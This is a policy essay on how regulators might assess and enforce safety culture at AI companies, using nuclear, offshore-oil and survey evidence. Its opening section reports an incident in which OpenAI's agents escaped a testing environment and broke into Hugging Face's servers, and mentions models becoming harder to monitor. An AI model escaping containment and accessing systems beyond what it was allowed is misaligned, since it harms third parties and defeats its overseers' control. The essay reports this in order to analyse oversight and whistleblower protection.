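OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around 1 October 2026 tested how far these protections reach. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company, Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

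The Associated Press reported both accounts of the dismissals on 9 October (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

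OpenAI has given few details in public. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. Korbak said the company told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as quoted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

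Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in more detail in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak had worked within policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had been seeking agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

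According to press reports later that month, OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people who work on security use them routinely. They also destroy the evidence that would show whether anything was leaked. In a letter dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

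A company whose models can break into other companies' servers has good reason to control who learns how they work, and safety staff see some of the most sensitive material. But OpenAI has not publicly identified any document that any of the three disclosed. Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence whether this was retaliation.

SB 53 would probably treat at least Korbak and Balesni as covered employees. It would not protect what they told METR or Greenblatt, because neither is an authority or a superior, and California's general whistleblower law also leaves disclosures to outside evaluators unprotected. A claim would have to rest on what they said inside OpenAI. Korbak had worked on finding out why its newest models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni had discussed monitoring with board members and executives. They would need to show that what they said internally disclosed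 a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, and that these disclosures contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then have to meet the clear and convincing evidence standard, and a vague reference to lost trust would not be enough.

European law is even less likely to help, assuming that the three worked in the United States. METR is not a competent authority under the Directive. The Directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as imminent danger, but private messages to a researcher are hard to describe as public disclosure. Under the proposed federal act, the 50-person threshold would not apply to them. But as introduced, the act protects reports to authorities, Congress and people inside the company, so it would probably not cover reports to METR either.

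Measure 8.3 has the same gap. As a signatory, OpenAI could fully match the non-retaliation example and still dismiss someone for talking to METR. This is odd because the Code elsewhere calls for companies to bring in independent evaluators, who depend on staff speaking to them frankly. Both the Code and SB 53 would close much of the gap by including company-appointed evaluators among the protected recipients.

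Wang says OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. If that is right, an airline applying just culture would have thanked her and fixed the account, though just culture would not have helped her if she had gone looking for the message. No AI law required OpenAI to show whether she had.

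The AI Office could still use Measure 8.3 to request the policy on outside contacts in force on the day of each disputed conversation and the written reasons for each dismissal. It could also ask how other staff who had dealt with METR were treated, and whether anyone outside the researchers' chain of command had reviewed the decisions before a guard escorted Korbak from the building. Millstone had a board of executives to carry out this kind of review.

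### Why retaliation is the easiest part to enforce

A ban on retaliation is easier to enforce in court than any other part of a safety culture requirement. Each case has a victim, a date and a person who made the decision, and there is usually evidence in emails and appraisals. Companies know what the rule forbids, and courts have decades of experience applying it in other industries. The NRC can punish a plant for dismissing an engineer who raised a safety concern without having to define a healthy culture. A court can also order the employer to give the employee her job back.

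Even so, many retaliation claims will fail. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. It is even harder to prove when the penalty is milder. The tester at the second AI company who objected to a launch and lost her place on the next project would hear from the company that the team had needed different skills.

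A lawful dismissal can also silence people. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Their former colleagues can see that three people who talked to outside safety groups lost their jobs, but do not know what the investigation found. The chilling effect could be severe even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. That request is sensible whoever is right, and an inspector could quickly check that the document exists.

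A ban on retaliation also does nothing for staff whose managers listen to their warnings and then ignore them. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin does not report that anyone punished the two employees. If nobody did, there was no retaliation to sanction, although this was probably the most important moment for safety in the affair. A right to a written answer would have forced a named executive to give that reason in writing.

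California later sued OpenAI over the attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General blames the company's internal culture but relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on whistleblower protection.

A retaliation rule also does not apply to the engineer at the second company if she never objects, whether because she saw what happened to the other tester or because objecting does not occur to her. She has suffered no retaliation to complain about, so a regulator that waits for complaints will not learn that she stayed silent.

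## Measuring culture with surveys, interviews and records

A regulator that wants to hear from staff who never complain has to approach them, usually through an anonymous survey, which is one of the examples in Measure 8.3. A full culture assessment adds interviews, observation and document review, and then compares the results.

### How an assessment works

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) covers five methods: document reviews, questionnaires, interviews, observations and focus groups. It presents them as a chance for an organisation to learn about itself, not as a search for faults. A regulator usually wants both to learn about the organisation and to find faults, and staff who know this will choose their words more carefully.

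Suppose assessors spend three weeks at the second AI company. They could start with the launch policy, the test logs, the history of the one-in-a-hundred limit and the reports that reached the head of safety. These records are hard to tailor afterwards, but they leave out anything that nobody wrote down.

A questionnaire then goes to all staff. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, a guide to safety culture for the US offshore oil industry, describes surveys as quick, fairly cheap and easy to compare between departments or years. It also warns that people read the same question differently and may be unable or unwilling to report on the deeper levels of a culture. For example, an engineer who never thinks of objecting can truthfully tick "comfortable" when asked about raising objections.

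Interviews let the assessors find out what people meant by their answers. In an aviation assessment tool from ICAO, managers describe their staff's attitude to safety, staff describe their colleagues' attitude, and both give examples. Managers also have to explain how they know. The engineer's manager might say that his testers always speak up but be unable to remember the last time one did. But interviews reach few people, and the interviewer knows who said what. The company can also prepare its staff for the interviews. Some of the people the expert panel interviewed said Boeing's lawyers had done this.

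Focus groups are quicker, and colleagues can help each other remember events, but few testers will contradict a manager in the same group. Where trust is low, the National Academies suggest forming each group from one level of the hierarchy, or even one department.

Assessors can also sit in on launch meetings and see how people respond when someone mentions a failed test. But people tend to behave better when assessors are watching, and three weeks may pass without a failed test to discuss.

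Comparing the sources is the most useful part. Suppose 85% of the second company's staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and the test log contains only passes. In interviews, however, three testers separately mention rerunning tests until the model passes, and usage logs from the company's chips show that the same toxic-gas test ran six times the night before a launch. The company could explain away any one of these facts, but explaining all of them together would be much harder.

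The methods disagree often enough that assessors should expect it. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) describes an assessment of Norway's national rail administration in which questionnaires and interviews gave different results. Rolfsen, a consultant and organisational psychologist, concluded that questionnaires alone were not enough. The National Academies note that people view the safety culture more favourably the more senior they are, because bad news does not readily reach senior staff. The gap between ranks is therefore more informative than the average if, for example, 98% of directors but only 60% of testers feel able to object.

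### Whether surveys predict safety

The best evidence that culture surveys measure something real comes from US nuclear power. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared survey answers with safety records at 63 plant sites, 97% of those operating in the country. About 100 randomly chosen people at each site received an invitation in the summer of 2010, and 48% responded, which gave 2,876 usable questionnaires, about 46 per site. Staff rated their agreement with 110 statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped 50 statements after a first look at the answers, then compared each site's average on the other 60 with its performance in 2010 and 2011.

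The table gives some of the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. A negative figure here means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks results that chance alone would rarely produce.

| Problem at the plant | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints from staff to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Heavier NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
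| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall survey score correlated significantly with six of the study's 11 measures in the year of the survey and seven in the year after, but the relationships are loose. The score and unplanned shutdowns in 2010, for example, shared about 14% of their variation (the square of their correlation). Suppose an inspector had to use only survey scores to guess which of two plants had more unplanned shutdowns that year. If both quantities followed bell curves, picking the plant with the worse score would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For the following year's shutdowns, it would be right about 59% of the time.

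Some questions worked better than others. Six statements measured willingness to raise concerns, which is close to what Measure 8.3 suggests asking about. Plants that scored well on these six had fewer unplanned shutdowns in both years and fewer complaints to the NRC in the second year. That fits the idea that people who trust their own managers have less reason to go to the regulator.

Statements about personal responsibility, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", were nearly useless because the average answer was 6.54 out of 7 and the scores were only weakly related to most of the performance measures. People rate their own attitudes generously, so a survey at an AI company should ask an engineer what her colleagues do with failed tests rather than what she would do.

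The direction of cause is a harder problem. A good culture may prevent shutdowns, but repeated unexpected shutdowns may also lower staff's opinion of management. The survey ran from June to August 2010, so many of that year's shutdowns had already happened when people answered. Old equipment or a shortage of money could also cause both the shutdowns and the low opinion of management. The 2011 figures help a little because they come after the survey, but a plant with problems in one year is likely to have them in the next, whatever its staff think. Morrow and colleagues say that a single survey and a set of correlations cannot establish cause.

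Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite the nuclear study, among others, as evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture improves. But that study compared different plants at a single point in time and did not track changes in their cultures. Zohar and Polachek's experiments with supervisors are better evidence for the claim, although they were small and short.

Other industries show relationships of about the same size. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Christian and co-authors found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and safety outcomes across six studies. Beus and co-authors found a correlation of −0.24 between safety climate and injury rates across 11 studies. Both figures include an upward correction for imperfect measurement.

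Clarke's meta-analysis is the most helpful on cause because it separated studies by timing. The correlation between survey scores and accidents was 0.22 in absolute terms in the 25 studies that looked back at past accidents, and 0.35 in the six that looked forward from the survey. If the link existed only because accidents led people to give worse answers, it should have been stronger in the backward-looking studies. But six studies are few, and research that followed organisations over time has had mixed results. Neal and Griffin tracked work groups for five years and found that climate predicted safe behaviour but did not directly predict the next year's accidents.

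Much of this research is also hard to apply to AI companies because it counts injuries such as cuts and falls, which are frequent enough to analyse. At the nuclear plants, the staff injury rate was the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. Nobody has comparable figures, in nuclear power or in AI, for the rare disasters that the EU calls systemic risk.

### Snorre A

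On 28 November 2004, the crew of Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea, were pulling tubing out of a damaged well when the movement sucked gas up from below. Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A* reports that the gas came up through the seabed, and that crew members sent to investigate an alarm found the sea beneath the platform "boiling". Thirty-five of the 216 people on board stayed to fight the blowout. They mixed heavy mud and pumped it down the well until the pressure dropped to zero the next morning. The regulator judged that only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented a major accident.

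Its investigators counted 28 breaches by Statoil (now Equinor) and its drilling contractor. They described poor risk assessment, too little management involvement and failures to follow the company's own documents. Statoil then commissioned a deeper study with university researchers. Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) reports the study's conclusion that the organisation had not sufficiently welcomed "professional objections and critical questions", which had weakened the safety barriers.

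Staff on Snorre A had completed a safety culture survey in 2003. In *Assessing safety culture*, the sociologist Stian Antonsen compared its results with two investigations of the blowout. The survey results were favourable, but the investigations described nearly the opposite. The earliest of the 28 breaches occurred more than a year before the blowout, so at least some of the problems had begun by 2003.

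The case shows that a platform can score well on a safety culture survey and still have serious weaknesses. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Antonsen could study the platform only after it had nearly blown up, and researchers rarely look for misleading surveys on platforms where nothing went wrong. Investigators who know about a blowout also judge earlier decisions more harshly than they would have at the time.

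The survey may have been accurate about the people who answered it. Of the 28 breaches, 21 happened onshore during planning and only seven on the platform. The regulator praised the crew who stayed, and Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, credit the crew's imagination with averting disaster. They blame the near-disaster on a culture of optimising business performance. A platform with capable, committed workers could score well on honest answers while planners on land created risks that the workers couldn't see. At an AI company, a survey of contented testers could similarly leave out the executives who set the launch date.

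A later study tried the same comparison with a more careful questionnaire. In *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) surveyed a Dutch military helicopter squadron in September 2013. For each of 28 topics, people chose among five descriptions of working life, which were shuffled and worded so that the best answer wasn't obvious. The answers suggested a fairly mature culture. In October, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The copilot had seen the post but didn't tell the rest of the crew because he thought it was far enough away. A similar accident had happened three years earlier.

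The researchers matched the accident investigation's findings to the survey topics and concluded that the survey had little predictive value except in reverse. One accident can't support a claim as strong as the one in their title. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members had answered the survey, and the researchers decided for themselves which level of maturity each finding represented. For instance, they counted the copilot's irritation at an irritated ground marshaller as a sign of the least mature level. The paper is still a useful warning that better wording doesn't solve the problem Antonsen found.

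The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. When survey scores share only 14% of their variation with shutdowns, many high-scoring plants will still have a bad year, and researchers who look for those plants will find them. A regulator can reasonably use survey scores to decide which ten of a hundred sites to visit first, but one company's score is not enough to justify exempting it from inspection or fining it. Morrow and colleagues add that no established threshold separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one.

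This problem is worse for AI companies. Nuclear researchers had 63 comparable sites and a common set of performance data. The AI Office supervises far fewer large developers, and they don't publish any measure comparable to a shutdown rate, so nobody could yet repeat the nuclear study on them.

Norway's regulator, Havtil, offers a good example of using survey results proportionately. The 2017 questionnaire in *RNNP*, its study of risk trends in the petroleum industry, showed safety culture getting worse, but the indicators of major-accident risk were improving. Havtil responded to this conflict by sending researchers to interview workers, and more of them now worried that recent changes might have had unintended effects on risk.

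### What a score of 85% can hide

Suppose an AI company sends an anonymous survey to its 1,000 staff. Of these, 600 answer, and 510 say they are comfortable raising concerns. The company reports a score of 85%, or 510 out of 600.

The true share also depends on the 400 people who did not answer. If none of them is comfortable, it is 510 out of 1,000, or 51%. If half are, it is 71%. If all are, it is 910 out of 1,000, or 91%. The answers don't show where in that range the true share lies.

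Staff who distrust an "anonymous" survey are among the most likely to skip it, and they are the people a regulator most wants to hear from. Many of those who didn't answer were probably just busy, as the company will say. The width of the range always equals the share of staff who did not answer, so 900 replies would shrink it from 40 percentage points to 10. Even the lower limit of 51% is too high if some staff ticked "comfortable" without meaning it.

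The average can also hide problems in the team that matters most. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 staff test models for dangerous capabilities, that 30 of them answer the survey, and that only six of those 30 (20%) are comfortable raising concerns. That result is alarming, but if 504 of the other 570 respondents (88%) are comfortable, the company still reports 85% overall. If all 30 testers had been comfortable, the company's figure would have been only four points higher, at 89%.

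A regulator should ask for results by team, but small groups are hard to keep anonymous. Suppose the testing department has four teams and the company withholds results for any team with fewer than five replies. It publishes figures for the whole department, where 24 of 30 respondents are uncomfortable, and for the three larger teams, where 20 of 26 are. Anyone can subtract to find that all four respondents in the smallest team are uncomfortable. If that team has only four members, their manager knows how each one answered.

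Written comments are riskier still. Staff at an AI company have particular reason to suspect that a language model could identify the author of an anonymous comment by its style. An outside administrator can give the company only a summary of the comments, but staff then have to trust the administrator.

Survey researchers have a partial remedy called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering whether they have seen someone hide a failed safety test. Those who get heads always say yes and those who get tails tell the truth, so a yes incriminates nobody. If 360 of 600 people say yes, about 300 of those answers come from the coin. The remaining 60 come from the 300 or so people who told the truth, which suggests that about 20% of staff have seen it happen.

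The coin flip in randomised response adds noise to the estimate. With 600 replies, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, but with 30 replies from the safety team, it is about 35. The method therefore works worst for the small team, where people most need protection. It works best for the whole company, but a company-wide average hides problems within one team.

### When the score becomes a target

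So far the second AI company has had no particular reason to care about its score. Now suppose a rule lets the AI Office fine any company where fewer than 80% of staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

The chief executive can improve the survey results without forging them. He can leave out contractors and time the survey to follow a speech about openness, the annual bonuses or a launch that the company delayed for safety. His managers can remind their teams that a poor result would bring in the regulator, slow the next release and hurt the share price, all of which may be true. A tester who owns shares in the company may then rate the culture highly without anyone threatening her.

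The score can also rise because critics leave. In the worked example, 90 people said they were not comfortable. If 30 of them resign or lose their jobs and nobody else changes their mind, the next survey will show that 510 out of 570 people are comfortable, or 89%. A company that dismissed everyone who objected openly would get a very high score from the remaining staff.

If the rule uses an average across many questions, the company can raise its score by improving the easiest answers. For example, emailing staff a link to the whistleblower policy will increase the share who know where to find it, which could offset a fall in the share who think a manager would delay a launch.

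Honest answers also become riskier. In an ordinary survey, the engineer may hope that a low rating will get the problem fixed, but under the 80% rule she may reasonably expect it to start a search for the disloyal team. Senior people have a similar worry, and the National Academies acknowledge that companies are cautious about producing reports that could expose them to sanctions or negligence claims. A company might avoid asking its most useful questions so that it has no answers on file.

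The simplest defence is to require an assessment without a pass mark, as Canada and California's refinery rule do, so that an honest low score breaks no rule. A regulator that wants to go further could combine several safeguards:

- An outside body runs the survey, holds the raw answers and reports to the regulator as well as the company.
- The questions stay the same from year to year and across companies, with a few additions for each company, so that nobody can drop one after a bad result.
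- The outside body picks the week, and the company learns of it only a few days ahead.
- The company reports how many people received the survey and how many answered, with separate figures for teams large enough to protect their members.
- People who left during the year get the survey too.

These measures have drawbacks. The National Academies note that staff may be franker with outsiders, but that a company that outsources the whole exercise can appear not to take the subject seriously. Its managers still have to present the results and say what they will change. Staff who never hear back will conclude that the survey was done only to satisfy the regulator, and fewer of them will answer the next one.

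Having an outsider run the survey would not fix the more basic problem that feelings are easy to influence and hard to check. Questions about events are better on both counts. "In the past six months, did you see anyone rerun a failed safety test without recording the first result?" is less flattering to answer than a question about comfort, but more useful. An inspector can also compare the replies with the test logs. If 12% of testers say they have seen this happen and the logs contain no failed tests, she has reason to look for unrecorded failures.

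Comparing survey answers with records can also help a company. Suppose only 60% of staff at the first AI company feel comfortable raising concerns, but its records show 40 reports in a year, written answers to all of them and two delayed launches. That company probably has a demanding staff and a healthier culture than its survey score reflects. Under the 80% rule it would pay a fine, while the second company would pass.

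Snorre A shows that a company can easily overlook an awkward survey answer even when it has no legal target to meet. In September 2005, nine months after the blowout, Equinor (2005) announced the results of a staff survey on its safe behaviour programme. About a third of employees feared a negative response if they spoke out when a colleague took chances. The project manager called the survey's evidence of a positive effect "very pleasing" but accepted that there was more to do. Two months later, the company said it had reviewed other parts of the organisation and found no weaknesses like those on Snorre. Speaking to a careless colleague is different from challenging a drilling plan, but fear of speaking out among a third of employees was too widespread to leave out of that conclusion.

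### Rating AI companies from outside

Outsiders have begun to rate AI companies without waiting for a regulator. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gives companies letter grades for safety, and the French non-profit SaferAI scores them on how well they manage risk. Both rely heavily on what the companies make public.

A rater can use public documents to judge some matters fairly, such as whether a company has published a safety framework, how exact its limits are and whether its whistleblower policy is public. These documents are much weaker evidence of culture. The two AI companies in the running example have identical policies, so a rater who read only those would give them the same grade. A company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy that nobody follows, or lower it by keeping a good one private. News reports add some information,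 but mostly about companies whose staff have already resigned, sued or leaked.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this criticism to outside assessments of AI in general. Most of these assessments use public information and publicly available products, which the paper calls valuable but insufficient. Readers rarely learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Two of the paper's many co-authors work at SaferAI, which produces outside ratings, so at least some raters seem aware of what they can't see, although the paper notes that its co-authors do not all endorse every claim.

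The paper proposes audits with access to confidential material, including governance records, staff interviews and figures on how a company divides its computing power. It defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At this level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole organisation. Level 4 would rule out serious deception by the company, but neither it nor level 3 is feasible yet. Because culture and governance change slowly, they can be assessed in depth periodically, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

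Auditors with that access could tell the two AI companies apart by comparing the interviews with the chip logs. They would still face the incentives that distort surveys. The paper therefore calls for standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and for auditors to set their own criteria instead of using the company's.

Some researchers would make safety culture part of the case that a developer must present before it may build or release a dangerous model. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the operational evidence for such a case, alongside information security and the capacity to respond to emergencies. In the paper's example, the developer must show that the risk of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons is below one in 100,000. No existing study would let anyone translate a survey score of 85% into a change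 in that probability. Evidence that testers reported failures, managers responded to them, and the launch was delayed would be more convincing.

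## Inspecting for culture: from single findings to a pattern

NRC inspectors assess culture at American nuclear plants mainly by examining ordinary failures, rather than by asking staff how they feel. When they find a valve in the wrong position or a repair that didn't hold, they note what kind of human or organisational weakness lay behind it. A single failure like this could happen at any plant, but if twenty in a year came from people skipping steps or rushing decisions, the plant probably has a wider problem.

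### Davis-Besse

The NRC strengthened this method after missing the pattern at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing the head of the reactor vessel, the heavy steel lid that helps contain the reactor's high-pressure water, found a large cavity in it. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure.

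There had been signs for years. After several refuellings, staff had left hard-to-reach boric acid deposits on the lid, and managers kept postponing a modification that would have made cleaning and inspection easier. Rust-coloured particles clogged the radiation monitors' filters, which staff had to change as often as every other day. They dealt with each problem separately. The NRC had wanted the plant to check its nozzles for cracks by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until mid-February. The owner, FirstEnergy, later concluded that its managers had put production ahead of safety. The plant stayed shut for two years.

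Inspectors already sorted the causes of their findings into broad groups, and regional offices looked for common themes, but no fixed number of findings made a theme. According to the revision history in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the agency added independent assessments of plants to its procedures in 2004 in response to its Davis-Besse task force. In June 2006 it made a larger change to "more fully address safety culture". The Commission, the presidential appointees who head the agency, had decided against a routine culture inspection at every plant, so the staff built on the findings inspectors were already recording.

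### From one failure to a cross-cutting issue

The current method, in Inspection Manual Chapter 0305, has six steps.

1. An inspector finds a performance deficiency. This means that the plant failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause.
2. The inspector decides whether the deficiency is more than minor. If it is, it becomes a finding, with a colour for its safety significance: green for very low, then white, yellow and red.
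3. The inspector tags the finding with the area where its main cause lay. The areas are human performance (how people did the work), problem identification and resolution (whether the plant notices and fixes its own faults), and the safety-conscious work environment.
4. Twice a year, the regional office counts the tags from the previous 12 months. Twenty findings in human performance, or 12 in problem identification and resolution, make a "cross-cutting theme".
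5. If the same theme appears in three assessment letters in a row, the third letter opens a "cross-cutting issue", which tells the plant that the NRC is concerned about the whole area.
6. The NRC follows up, and may ask the plant to assess its safety culture.

The rule is much stricter when staff are afraid to speak. A theme can rest on a single finding that affected more than one person, a letter from the NRC warning of a chilling effect, or a serious enforcement action for discrimination against someone who raised a concern. The NRC looks back 18 months for these and waits until the fourth letter to open an issue, because fear among staff takes longer to overcome.

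In a hypothetical example, a plant's inspectors record 9 human performance findings in the second half of 2026, then 12, 10, 11 and 10 in the next four half-years.

| Twelve months ending | Findings | What the regional office does |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 9 + 12 = 21 | Reports a theme for the first time |
| December 2027 | 12 + 10 = 22 | Reports it again and considers checking the plant's corrective actions |
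| June 2028 | 10 + 11 = 21 | Opens a cross-cutting issue |
| December 2028 | 11 + 10 = 21 | Reports the issue again and may request a culture assessment |

The issue opens about two years after the first of these findings, when inspectors have recorded 42. The request for an assessment would come around March 2029. If the plant had had nine findings in the first half of 2028 instead of 11, its total for that year would have been 19, and the count of consecutive letters would have restarted at zero. Findings in each area are also counted separately, so a plant with 19 findings in human performance and 11 in problem resolution has no theme.

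The regional office requests the culture assessment rather than requiring it, and can skip this step if the plant is making reasonable progress. It would typically ask for an "independent" assessment, which staff from the company's other plants can carry out if they have no responsibility for the areas they examine. NRC inspectors then check whether the plant is dealing with the weaknesses identified in the assessment. If the issue continues and these options run out, senior NRC officials may meet with the company's board of directors.

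This is slow, but it avoids some of the trouble that Norway's regulator had with BP. The NRC can show a plant's operator a list of findings, each with its own facts, and ask why so many have similar causes, instead of having to persuade the operator from one accident that the plant's culture is bad.

### How often the alarm goes off

The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) reviewed how the programme had worked since 2015, when the agency raised its thresholds. Until 2026, inspectors also tagged each finding with one of 23 narrower categories, called aspects. Six findings with the same aspect made a theme, up from four before 2015. Over roughly ten years, plants crossed the threshold for a whole area 12 times and for a single aspect six times. The NRC opened only two cross-cutting issues, one about a safety-conscious work environment and a more recent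 one about human performance.

The pre-2015 threshold would have produced 89 themes, half of which lasted only one assessment period. The staff concluded that plants were correcting their weaknesses before the NRC needed to open an issue. That may be right, but some inspectors told the staff that the programme's thresholds were too high, which would also explain why there were only two issues in ten years.

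The best argument for counting tags is that they seem to predict trouble. According to the same paper, plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as other plants to drop out of the best performance category within a year. They were also nearly twice as likely to have a precursor event, meaning an equipment failure or upset that brings a plant measurably closer to an accident. The first result is partly expected, because a plant with many findings is more likely to have a serious one, and serious findings lower its category. The second is more persuasive because the NRC identifies precursors through a separate risk analysis, though neither result shows that culture was the cause.

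The NRC's review of how effectively it oversees safety culture was less favourable, finding that the cross-cutting programme "has not been able to fully meet the stated objectives". It considered regular visits to assess culture directly, and estimated that a week on site would take 60 to 80 inspection hours. Regional managers proposed a less demanding alternative: NRC managers would talk to a plant about any cultural concern that came up in a quarterly review. The agency added guidance on such concerns to its manual in 2024.

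### What the Commission changed in 2026

On 26 January 2026, the Commission kept the cross-cutting programme, which some in the industry wanted to abolish, but dropped the 23 aspects (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Inspectors now choose tags only from the three areas. The staff had argued that many failures have several causes, so inspectors and plants spent a lot of effort debating which aspect fitted best, especially when a plant was close to a threshold.

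The staff also argued that areas were a stronger indicator of cultural problems because plants had crossed the area thresholds twice as often as the aspect thresholds. This doesn't follow. The area thresholds may be easier to cross, and the comparison doesn't show which thresholds were more often right about a plant's culture. The change also gives plant managers less to work on, since "twenty human performance findings" is less specific than "six findings in which people went ahead although they were unsure".

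A second decision, on 25 March, may matter more for culture, although it is mostly about other things. In a further memorandum in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) series, the Commission approved a smaller programme of routine inspections and a narrower test for what counts as a finding. The NRC staff's plan would cut routine inspection by 38%, from about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site to 1,245. The Commission changed some details of that plan. It kept a team inspection of how plants find and fix their problems, which the staff had wanted to fold into other work, but made it less frequent and cut the team from four people to two. The team will now look only at the plant's corrective action programme. It previously also examined whether plant workers felt free to raise concerns, which resident inspectors will still monitor.

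Under the old test, an inspector could treat a deficiency as a finding if they reasonably saw it as a possible precursor to something worse. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) replaced this with a test of "actual impact", which took effect on 18 May. A mistake that shuts down the reactor is a finding, but one that only makes a shutdown more likely is usually minor, which means it does not count as a finding. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) gives another example. A deficiency is a green finding if a safety system stayed operable only because the plant repaired it or found a workaround, and minor if the system stayed operable without such help.

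### Whether fewer findings leave fewer signs of culture

A deficiency that no longer counts as a finding gets no tag. Suppose the new test turns a third of the invented plant's findings into minor deficiencies. Its yearly count would fall from 21 or 22 to 14 or 15, so it would never have a theme, let alone an issue. It would reach 20 findings only if it had 30 deficiencies that would have been findings under the old test.

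The deficiencies that disappear are also likely to be the best evidence of habits. Whether a skipped step disables a pump depends partly on luck, but the habit of skipping steps is the same either way. At Davis-Besse, the clogged filters were a nuisance that staff could manage by changing them, and an inspector applying an actual-impact test might well have called each episode minor.

The NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* acknowledges that low-level problems are a key part of assessing safety culture and that the changes reduce the chances of noticing "subtle degradations". It also accepts that the thresholds for themes will have to change. In January the Commission had told the staff to re-evaluate them or propose another objective method. But the manual issued on 14 May, four days before the new test took effect, still requires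 20 and 12 findings. Until the NRC lowers those numbers, the programme will be less sensitive than it was in 2025, when it already produced hardly any issues.

The staff gave several reasons for going ahead:

- The old test was subjective. NRC regions had recorded very different numbers of green findings, with the gap peaking in 2013, and training in 2015 had only partly solved the problem.
- The same green label covered a harmless slip in a calculation and a fault that disabled equipment, which made inspection reports hard for the public to interpret.
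- Plants have become safer by most of the NRC's measures. Precursor events have fallen by about 60% over 25 years, and there are about half as many sudden reactor shutdowns a year as in the early 2000s.
- Congress passed a law in 2024 telling the agency to make its inspections more efficient, and a 2025 executive order told it to reduce unnecessary burdens.

In its ratings for 2025, the NRC placed five reactors in the second of its five performance categories and none in a lower one. That record looks good, but the ratings mostly measure equipment and events, so a decline in culture could take years to show up in them, as it did at Davis-Besse.

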